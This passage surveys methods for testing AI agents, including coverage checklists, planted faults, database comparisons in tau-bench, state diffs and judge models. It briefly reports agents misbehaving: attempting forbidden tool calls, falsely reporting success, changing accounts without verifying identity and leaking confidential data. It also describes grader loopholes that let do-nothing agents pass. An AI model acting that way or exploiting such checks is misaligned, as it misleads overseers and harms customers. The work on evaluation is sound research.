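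AgentAssay can also summarize each trace as 14 numbers, including the mix of tools used, the number of steps and the cost, and test whether their averages have changed. This test had an 86% chance of detecting a change in behaviour according to the main results, but 79% according to another passage. Comparing pass rates detected nothing, which is unsurprising because the pass rate stayed at 100% and Bhardwaj had not made any agent worse. The result shows that the method is sensitive to changes in behaviour, including harmless ones, but not that it finds regressions.

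The largest saving the report claims, 100%, comes from analysing old traces without running the agent. This is a sensible way to measure coverage, but a new version of the agent has no traces yet, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing it for regressions still requires live runs.

### Agents, links and hand-overs

Some systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own tools. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, May 2026) proposes a checklist for such systems. A program reads the system's code and lists every agent, every tool that an agent may or may not use, and every hand-over from one agent to another. The tests should exercise each item.

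Their main example is an airline system that OpenAI published as sample code. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to an agent that answers common questions or one that books seats:

| The tests should exercise | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | The seat-booking agent | 3 |
| Each allowed tool link | The seat-booking agent may change a seat | 2 |
| Each restricted tool link | The question-answering agent must not change a seat | 4 |
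| Each hand-over | The triage agent passes a request to the seat-booking agent | 4 |

Testing a restricted link requires a conversation in which the agent must not make the forbidden call. For example, a tester could ask the question-answering agent to change a seat, then check that it did not call `update_seat`. The absence of the call does not show that the restriction was tested, because a conversation about baggage would not contain the call either. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restricted link as covered only if the trace has explicit evidence that the conversation challenged the restriction, such as a refusal or a blocked call.

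For each item, a language model writes a user message that should produce the required behaviour without naming the agent or tool. It has up to five attempts and receives the trace after each one. In one system, a general assistant had to hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages failed because the general assistant answered them itself, twice in Spanish. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish "or connect me with someone who can assist in Spanish", and the assistant handed over.

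Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the method on ten systems with 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 items in total. The generated tests exercised 45 of 65 allowed links (69%) and 31 of 41 hand-overs (76%). Most of the missed items either could be reached only after two or more hand-overs or involved two specialists with overlapping roles. The testing software could not call some of the listed tools, so full coverage may be impossible even with better messages.

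On the restricted links, agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 of 248 cases. In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to try a web search it was not allowed to make. The other 225 cases are weak evidence that the restrictions hold. In the airline system, for example, requests to change a seat tended to go straight to the seat-booking agent, so the question-answering agent may never have received a request that could prompt the forbidden call. The study also ran each evaluation only once, with simulated tools and GPT-4.1 mini, an old model.

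### Planting faults in the workflow

Tests can exercise a link without being able to detect a fault in it. To measure detection, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, altered the same ten systems in fourteen ways, making one change at a time:

| Part of the system | Deliberate faults |
|---|---|
| Hand-overs | Remove one, send it to a different agent, reverse it, or add a new one |
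| Tools | Remove an allowed link, switch it to a different tool, rename a tool, or make a tool return errors or malformed data |
| Restrictions | Turn a restriction into a permission, turn a permission into a restriction, or remove a restriction without adding a permission |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or delete an agent's instructions |

The November study has three ways to count a fault as detected:

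- **Structure:** the agents use different tools, make different hand-overs or trigger different restrictions than before.
- **Outcome:** the system now refuses a task that it used to complete, or the reverse, or its steps change.
- **Safety:** an agent succeeds in making a call that the original system forbids.

Because agents vary from run to run, the researchers ran each test three times on each version and used the majority result. They compared the full structural checklist with three smaller sets of tests. The "developer" set covers agents within two hand-overs of the start, along with the tools those agents are allowed to use. The "task" set has one test for reaching each agent and, if the agent has tools, one for using a tool. The "random" set is a 10% sample of the checklist.

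| Set of tests | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| Task | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Random | 49% | 51% | 40% |
| Full checklist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are guaranteed, because the percentages include only faults that the full checklist can detect. Of the 1,084 altered systems, the checklist missed 101 when judged by structure and 74 when judged by outcome. Some of these changes may have had no effect that any test could find, but others may be real faults that the checklist failed to catch.

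Of the 101 faults that it missed by structure, 70 were of two kinds. In 35 cases, a tool returned errors or malformed data. An agent can call the right tool, receive useless data and carry on, so the list of calls stays the same. Checking the outcome reduced these misses to 18. In the other 35, the researchers had removed a restriction without adding a permission. One passage in the paper suggests that this fault can let a blocked call through, but others say that the tool remains unavailable, in which case there may be little to detect.

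The smaller sets have lower scores partly because they have fewer tests. The airline checklist has 13 items, so a 10% sample has about one. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of tests. Still, the safety results support including tests that target restrictions. The smaller sets missed 44% to 60% of the faults that led to a forbidden call under the full checklist, because they reached those calls only by chance.

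### How well do developers test their own agents?

Line coverage is still useful for the harness, the code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly the developers of ten popular open-source agents had tested them. It concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call and selects the function to run. This code made up 22% of an agent's lines on average.

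The table gives the results for that code. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests reach. The last column gives the share of planted faults that made at least one test fail.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
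| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 44% | 41% | 34% |

About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests did not detect them. So even for ordinary code, coverage sets an upper limit on which faults tests can find but does not guarantee that they find them.

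Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high scores to reusable helpers that imitate valid model responses and tool exchanges. Without these helpers, a test often fails to get past the first few checks in the harness. Their generator, HarnessTester, takes such requirements into account and found 88 previously unknown bugs, 69 of which the agents' developers have confirmed. One was in Browser Use, which controls a web browser. Browser Use normally hides passwords and similar secrets when it saves a history of its actions, but it left secrets inside nested lists readable.

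Even good tests can miss many bugs. The researchers gave the generator the locations of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, without describing the bugs, and its tests exposed only 43. The best general-purpose generators exposed two. Tests like these also usually replace the model with prepared responses, so they can check whether the harness handles a refund request from the model correctly, but not whether the model requests refunds for the right customers.

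### No accepted standard

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (August 2026) that agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy. Developers instead pick unusual cases from their knowledge of the field, sample traces, or settle on a failure rate they can tolerate. This makes it hard to compare tests across projects. Huo and colleagues call for a formal measure that accounts for random behaviour and covers aspects such as tool choices, memory and hand-overs.

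Bhardwaj had already published formal measures by then, as had Kahani and Bagherzadeh, so the main gap is evidence for adopting one of them. AgentAssay covers much of what Huo and colleagues ask for, but nobody has shown that tests that score higher on it find more faults. The mutation study provides some evidence of this kind for the structural checklist, although its comparison favoured the largest set of tests. The checklist also counts a link as covered after one success, so it doesn't measure pass^k, the share of tasks on which k attempts all succeed. AgentEval's boundary counts are no substitute, because the total number of boundaries is unknown.

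Huo and colleagues also want a measure of side effects, which neither proposal provides. AgentAssay's state coverage describes the agent's own situation, not the records in a company's database. The structural tests used simulated tools that only recorded the calls, so the link to `update_seat` could count as covered even though no passenger's seat had changed.

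## How is success read from the state of a service?

If a tester controls the airline's database, a program can check whether a passenger's seat has really changed. It can compare the database's final contents with a stored copy of the correct result, or list everything that changed and check the list. The best-known test that compares final contents is tau-bench. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 and has since extended it twice.

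### Comparing the final database with a stored answer

Each task in the original tau-bench comes with a list of the tool calls that a correct agent would use to change the database. After the conversation, the test software does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the database as the agent left it. A hash is a short code calculated from all the records, so changing any record gives a different code.
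2. It reloads the original database and runs the listed calls on it.
3. It computes the hash of the result.
4. It passes the agent if the two hashes match and the agent's replies contain any facts that the task requires, such as the amount of a refund.

The agent can therefore look up records in any order, or look one up twice, without failing.

Tau-bench's state check catches changes to unrelated records. In the original code, the hash covers the whole database, so an agent that changes the correct reservation but also cancels another customer's flight will fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) correctly says that tau-bench checks both relevant and irrelevant parts of the database, but *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) incorrectly says that it checks only the target state and that an agent could therefore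 alter something else unnoticed.

Under this kind of scoring, an agent's success depends much more on its write calls than on its reads. *SABER*, an Amazon study (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compared the number of calls in each run with the number in a successful one. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write reduced the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing read reduced them by 19%. The difference is partly due to the scoring, because a read can't change the hash.

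### When nothing should change

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected final state is the original database. But an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had scored only 35% on the airline tasks. They also found that the software checks replies by looking for the expected text anywhere in what the agent writes, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass another 2% of airline tasks.

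Comparing databases can't distinguish a refusal based on the policy from a failure to do anything. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish the scores of trivial agents alongside the others, so that readers know how much an agent could score without solving the tasks. Testing each rule with requests it allows and requests it forbids would also expose an agent that never acts.

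### Errors in the stored answers

An agent can also fail because the stored answer is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task and found answers that broke the benchmark's own policies. In one retail task, the stored answer was to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In one airline task, it was to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer did not want to do.

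Other tasks had more than one acceptable result. For example, a new booking could include no checked bags or three free ones, but only the first matched the stored answer. Also, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out details that the simulated customer needed. A customer with two credit cards might be told to pay with "the credit card" when only one of them matched the stored answer.

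Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They published a corrected version called tau-bench Verified, which changed the order of the three models they tested, all now old:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
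| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first without any change to the model. Researchers who run a Princeton University leaderboard took the simpler approach of removing faulty tasks. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version with only the other 26.

Sierra has since corrected its own tasks. Its announcement of the 2026 version, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits many of the fixes to Amazon's review and others to outside contributors, including Anthropic. But *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the airline, retail and telecom tasks to Japanese, reported in October that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. Some had no solution, while others required the agent to guess which of several payment cards the stored answer used.

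Yano and colleagues repaired the invalid tasks they found. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 78% of runs on the six repaired airline tasks, which were in Japanese, and in 28% of runs on the English originals. These percentages are rough because each task had only three runs. The change of language is unlikely to explain the gain, since the same model did about ten points worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repair.

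Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the software averages its results. If an agent returned an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated this as a technical problem and retried up to three times. If the problem persisted, it left the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply but still scored 93.3%. When they counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models, which rarely return empty replies.

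Counting empty replies as failures catches an agent that stays silent, but not one that refuses every request. The refusing agent still passes any task where the database should end up unchanged and the reply doesn't have to contain a particular fact.

### Users who can act

In the first tau-bench, only the agent could change anything. This is unrealistic for technical support, where the customer often has to restart a device or change a setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools for checking it and 15 for changing it, such as `toggle_airplane_mode`. The agent has its own tools for the phone company's customer records, but it can't operate the phone. The state of the service thus includes two databases, one for the agent and one for the customer.

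Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks by combining small faults, each defined by three kinds of function:

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Creates the fault | Turn airplane mode on |
| Fixes it | The customer toggles airplane mode |
| Checks the result | The phone's service status must be "connected" |

They sorted the faults into 15 groups so that faults in the same group were alternatives or could not occur together. A program built tasks by taking at most one fault from each group, which produced 2,285 combinations. The benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114. For every task, the program creates the faults, applies the fixes and confirms that all the checks succeed. It also confirms that the problem remains until the last fix. Because every task begins with something broken, an agent that does nothing can't pass.

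The telecom tasks have a different weakness: they use only these checks to decide success and do not compare the whole database with a stored answer. An agent that restored a customer's connection but also changed an unrelated account would pass unless one of the checks covered that account. Pysklo and colleagues' criticism applies to these tasks, although it is wrong about the original tau-bench.

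Giving the simulated customer tools made it more reliable. It can read the phone's status from a tool instead of making it up. Barres and colleagues found critical errors by the customer in 6% of telecom conversations, compared with 12% in the older retail tasks. But the success rates of 2025's agents fell by around 20 percentage points when they had to guide a customer instead of operating all the tools themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models reported at the time, solved 49% of the telecom tasks. In Yano and colleagues' Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 solved 99.4%, so these tasks can no longer distinguish between the best models.

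The 2026 version, tau3-bench, also added live voice calls. Its banking agent has to search 698 company documents for the right procedure, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. The agent must find such a tool and unlock it, or hand it to the customer, before anyone can use it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's notes on running the benchmark. The software still decides success from the database, for instance by checking that the agent opened a dispute or froze a card. When Sierra released the benchmark, GPT-5.2 had the best score, about 25%. Giving models the exact documents they needed raised the best score only to 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

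### Listing what changed

Comparing whole databases shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify what it is. It also requires every field to match the stored answer, which is awkward for text that an agent could reasonably word in several ways. A state diff avoids both problems by listing the records that the run added, deleted and modified.

Suppose a hotel has three bookings, and the traveller with booking QX71 asks for a room away from the elevators. The agent mistakenly adds the request to booking QX72. It then adds the request to QX71 but doesn't remove it from QX72.

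| Booking | Special requests before | Special requests after |
|---|---|---|
| QX71 | (empty) | away from elevators |
| QX72 | crib in room | away from elevators |
| QX73 | late arrival | late arrival |

A program can work out the state diff by matching the bookings by reference number:

- **Added:** none. Every reference in the final table was there at the start.
- **Deleted:** none. Every reference from the start is still there.
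- **Modified:** QX71, from empty to "away from elevators", and QX72, from "crib in room" to "away from elevators".

The change to QX71 is intended. The change to QX72 is a collateral change, so another guest will arrive to find no crib. A test that checked only QX71 would pass this run.

Pysklo and colleagues built Agent-Diff, published in February 2026, around lists like this. The author of a test declares conditions that the list must meet. Each condition has four parts, which for this example would be:

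| Part of the condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of change | Modified |
| Table | Bookings |
| Which records | The reference is QX71, and the special requests contain "away from elevators" |
| Expected count | 1 |

Exactly one record matches, so the agent meets the condition. The special requests only have to contain the phrase, so "please give me a room away from elevators" would also be acceptable. The expected count gives some protection against a badly written condition. If this one had left out QX71, two records would match and the condition would fail.

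The program then looks for changes that no condition explains. It ignores fields the author listed as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update. Any other unexplained change sets the score for the whole task to zero. Here, no condition explains the change to QX72, so the agent gets no credit for adding the request to QX71.

Agent-Diff calculates an overall score as follows:

score = (conditions met in runs without unexplained changes) / (all conditions)

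If an agent meets eight of a task's ten conditions, the task normally contributes 8 out of 10 to the score. If the agent also deletes an unrelated file, the task contributes 0. Tasks with many conditions count for more than simple ones. Pysklo and colleagues also report a stricter pass rate, the share of runs that meet every condition and make no unexplained changes.

The task author therefore needs to think of every harmless change in advance. If an API updates a counter that the author forgot to exclude, a correct agent will score zero. To prevent this, Pysklo and colleagues reviewed each task's conditions and ignored fields by hand.

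The main idea of the state-diff method, which their paper presents as new, had already been used in AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps for tasks such as shopping and sending messages. AppWorld's tests check how the database has changed, accept different ways of completing a task, and fail an agent that causes what the benchmark's creators call "collateral damage".

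### How Agent-Diff generates its tests

Agent-Diff covers four services that many companies use: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for managing projects, and Google Calendar. The agent writes short programs that send requests to these services. The test software redirects the requests to local replicas, each backed by a database. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the same data, and the software saves all the tables just before and just after the agent works.

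Pysklo and colleagues built the replicas from public information, including the services' documentation and official programming libraries, and compared how they behaved with how the real APIs did. The replicas need to match the real services only for the kinds of request the tasks use. Agent-Diff treats notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them. An agent that changed a meeting's time three times before getting it right could therefore have a perfect diff, even if a real calendar would have sent every guest three emails.

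To generate a task, the team first chooses how many API calls it should need. The probability of k calls is proportional to

e^(−0.3 × (k − 1)), for k from 1 to 40

This favours short tasks, since each task length is about 26% less likely than the one a call shorter. The team then picks that many endpoints at random from one service, with equal probability. Unlike the generators that follow a dependency graph, this method ignores whether one call can supply what the next one needs. Instead, a language model (Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro) has to invent a situation in which all the calls make sense. It writes the user's request, the conditions, and usually the starting data, although people wrote some of that data in advance.

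In one Box task, the user asks the agent to search for text files about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. There are two copies of the same file, one in the history folder and one misfiled elsewhere. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. One condition requires the deletion, and another requires the tag.

Human reviewers discarded or regenerated tasks that the agent could not carry out. They also made some tasks harder by removing identifiers from the request, introducing typos or adding similar records that could confuse the agent. The final 224 tasks use 108 endpoints and need at least 5.3 calls on average (range 1 to 24). In 147 of them, the agent has to look up identifiers that the request leaves out.

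Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, all now well behind the best. These are the results when the models received no documentation for the APIs:

| Model | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.5 | 60% |
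| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

The two measures can rank agents differently. Grok-4.1-Fast had a slightly higher score than Gemini-3-Flash, but its pass rate was 15 points lower. A company that needs the whole job done would care more about the pass rate.

The order in the middle of the table is also uncertain because the published scores are slightly inconsistent. All the models had the same tasks, so each model's overall score should be a weighted average of its scores on the four services, with the same weights for every model. But no single set of weights can produce both Qwen3-VL's overall score and Llama-4-Scout's.

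Giving the models documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by 7 points. With documentation, scores rose by 19 points on tasks involving Box's Hub API, compared with 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Box introduced the Hub API in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. A test built on a well-known API may therefore partly measure what a model remembers about it, and an agent that does well on such a test could do worse on a company's internal API.

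In one hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub and put some files in it. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature, got empty results, and reported success. With documentation, it created the hub, added the files, and checked the contents. Only the second run passed the state diff.

### When a fail verdict is wrong

A verdict can be wrong because the checker rejects correct work or because no agent could complete the task. Fixing the checker means making it accept every correct result, while a broken task needs repair or removal.

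In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in a July audit of five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs, mostly by clicking and typing. Two language models reviewed the actions and screenshots from 150 published runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures. Two groups of people then separately reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

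The audit found that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. Faulty checkers caused 16 of these (10.7% of the total) and broken tasks caused 7 (4.7%). In another 5 runs, the evidence was too incomplete to decide.

| Benchmark | What it mainly checks | Fail verdicts examined | Faulty checker | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | The final state of a computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
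| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business platform | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

A faulty WebArena checker rejected an agent's answer that correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. One broken OSWorld task was to show the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, one search engine returned an error and another then blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA.

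The audit found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena, which is the closest of the five to a database check on a business service. But it covered only 24 WorkArena runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. State checks can also be wrong, and OSWorld's sometimes rejected valid solutions that their designers had not anticipated. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

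The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all runs. If an agent failed 40% of its tasks and 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, its true success rate would be about 66% instead of the reported 60%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since OSWorld supplied more than a third of the runs.

Dong and colleagues did not examine runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes, so their audit does not estimate how many of those were wrong. There is reason to expect that some were. Zhu and colleagues point out that the state checks in OSWorld and WebArena cover only what the task is about, so an agent could complete a task, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

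## When is the final state not enough?

Suppose two hotel guests each ask an agent to move a booking from Friday to Saturday. The hotel's policy requires the agent to describe any change and get the guest's agreement before making it. One agent explains that Saturday costs $40 more and waits for the guest to agree. The other calls `modify_booking` immediately. Both bookings end up on Saturday at the same price, so the state diffs are identical and both runs pass, even though the second guest never agreed to pay the extra $40.

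Misuse of private data may not show in the final state either. An agent leaves the database unchanged when it opens a file it doesn't need or tells a customer something confidential in the chat. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes tasks in which a confidential value, such as the company's internal discount guidance, sits next to the answer to a customer's question. The agent should answer the question without revealing the value or denying that it exists. In another task, the company has decided to share a score it used to keep internal, so the agent should share it.

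The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one task in which the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes include a reminder, which only colleagues should receive, to consider suing that company.

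The report doesn't name the models. When Singapore ran its own scenarios, Model A did the task fully correctly in 23 of 60 runs, but handled the data safely in only 10 of those 23. Model B was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs and safe in all 60. An agent that never sends the email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes excluded such cases from the safety scores and counted them separately.

### Matching the expected calls

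The strictest way to judge an agent's path is to compare its calls with a reference sequence. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, ACL 2025) does this with 109 conversations covering 86 APIs. One person wrote both the user's and the agent's side of each conversation. As in Zendesk's tests, the model starts each of the 506 tests from a correct history, which here stops just before the agent makes a call. The model writes the next call, and a program compares its function name and arguments with the reference without running the call. Text arguments can earn partial credit for a similar meaning, but other arguments must match exactly.

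If the reference has several calls in a row, the program multiplies their scores, so three calls that each score 0.8 give about 0.51. The best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored about 41% overall, and every model scored zero on chains of four or more calls. These models are now old, and the method may have marked down some good answers.

In one conversation, a user wants to book a flight to Naples for their boss. The reference agent looks up the airport code for Manila, then the one for Naples in Italy, and then searches for flights. A model that looked up Naples first would lose credit, although the order of the two lookups makes no difference. The user then explains that they meant Naples, Florida. A model that asked "Which Naples?" would have served the user better than the reference agent, but it would have failed the test because the program required a call.

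Alkhouli and colleagues acknowledge that different conversations can achieve the same goal. They fixed the conversation history to isolate each decision and avoid errors by a simulated user.

Matching calls by position is even less forgiving. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, use this formula as one of four measures:

sequence accuracy = (positions where the tool names match) / (number of expected calls)

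Suppose the expected calls are `get_booking`, `modify_booking` and `update_ticket`. An agent that first looks up the customer and then makes all three calls scores 0 out of 3, because each call is one place late. The same agent would get full marks on their coverage measure, which ignores order and extra calls.

### Required and forbidden events

A more flexible approach is to specify only the events that matter. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, an Apple benchmark, call required events "milestones" and forbidden events "minefields". In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

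1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, either before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after both earlier milestones.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The agent can try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again without losing credit. A program matches each milestone to the most similar step that the required order allows, scores the similarity from 0 to 1, and averages the scores across milestones. If the run matches a minefield at all, the whole score becomes zero.

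Minefields mainly test whether an agent recognizes that it can't do a task. In one scenario, the user asks a question that depends on the current time, but the agent has no tool for finding it. Any call to `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the time between two moments, would use an invented value. GPT-4 made the call anyway and scored zero.

A drawback of this approach is the human work it requires, as two experts wrote and checked the events for 1,032 scenarios. Averaging milestone scores can also hide a missed step. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses *ToolSandbox*, counts any score above 0.55 as a success. With four milestones, a run that matched three perfectly and missed the other would score 0.75 and pass.

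### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

An agent's instructions already contain many rules about how it should work. Microsoft's AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe, uses a language model to extract them. It also predicts the steps and final state for each task. Here are some examples for an airline agent:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Replies | Do not make subjective comments |
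| Order of actions | Make one tool call at a time, and do not write to the user in the same message |
| Arguments | Any payment method must be in the customer's profile |
| Predicted plan | Look up the reservations, cancel the duplicates, then look again to confirm |

Other language-model prompts then check the trace against each type of rule and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score among the most important checks.

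Sharma and colleagues analysed 424 runs of tau2-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all old models now. Of the 58 Claude runs that passed the benchmark's outcome checks, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Many of the breaches were minor. The most common one across all of Claude's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which happened 449 times. More seriously, in seven instances o4-mini changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity.

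Some of the rules AgentPex checks are its own guesses. In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two conflicting reservations. The agent cancelled the right ones, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking them up again afterwards. The second lookup is a sensible precaution, but it came from the predicted plan, not from a rule AgentPex had found in the airline's policy.

AgentPex is also a poor substitute for checking the outcome. Its check on replies tended to score failed runs lower than successful ones, but it separated them only weakly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 (guessing would give 0.5). Sharma and colleagues say AgentPex doesn't replace checks written by people. They also warn that one mistake can break several overlapping rules, and that developers may stop paying attention if AgentPex reports every small breach.

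Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for breaches in the original tau-bench. They had GPT-5 judge whether each agent followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the user's wishes and answered their questions. They then counted a run as successful only if it passed both the benchmark and all six checks:

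| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: passed with no breach | Airline: passed | Airline: passed with no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks until breaches were counted. A manual review of all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but failed a check confirmed the failure in about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. The review couldn't show how many breaches the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped it.

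In this study, 27% to 78% of successful runs contained a breach, depending on the agent and domain. Rabinovich and colleagues found a much lower range, 8% to 17%, but they tested other agents and counted only skipped checks. Cao and colleagues also counted inaccurate statements, and AgentPex counted even matters of style. A rate of hidden breaches is therefore hard to interpret without the list of rules the study checked.

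### What a judge model can see

A program can easily check whether one call came before another, but it has more trouble deciding whether an email reveals a secret in different words or whether an agent has described a refund rule correctly. A language model can read the text and the tool calls together. In the study by Baek and colleagues, the judge examined the arguments of the call that sent an email, so it could find a leak that the agent's final reply didn't mention.

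Researchers usually measure a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with people's. The share of matching verdicts can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other, so many studies use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the actual share of matching verdicts and e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows why correcting for chance matters, although it compared a judge with a program rather than with people. Both checked whether an agent's answer was supported by its tool results, and their verdicts matched on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge marked 6.4% of the answers as supported and the program marked 20.9%, so about 75.4% of the verdicts would have matched by chance, and kappa was only 0.09.

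Three 2026 studies measured agreement with people: *SkillForgeBench* (2026), *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) and *ToolTurns* (2026).

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | Individual items in a scoring guide | 0.90–0.91 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Whether the agent achieved each subgoal | 0.84–0.92 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the agent succeeded at the task | 0.68 |
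| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of the quality of the dialogue | 0.53 |

Judges seem to do better on narrow questions, though the studies used different tasks and models. The figures for subgoals are somewhat inflated because they count every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. In *SkillForgeBench*, two runs of the same judge, GPT-5.5, disagreed on 3.3% of decisions, about as often as each disagreed with the human reviewer.

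*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern with coding agents. Older judges such as Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with people on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read. They had trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log. Baek and colleagues therefore made their criteria as specific as possible, asking, for example, whether any email disclosed an API key rather than "sensitive information".

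An LLM judge can be wrong even when the question is specific. In the 2025 CONFETTI study, GPT-4o mini judged whether models had invented arguments in their API calls. When Alkhouli and colleagues gave it the human-written reference calls, it accepted only 83.1% of the arguments. Some of the references may have been wrong, but a judge that rejects about a sixth of their arguments needs checking before anyone relies on it.

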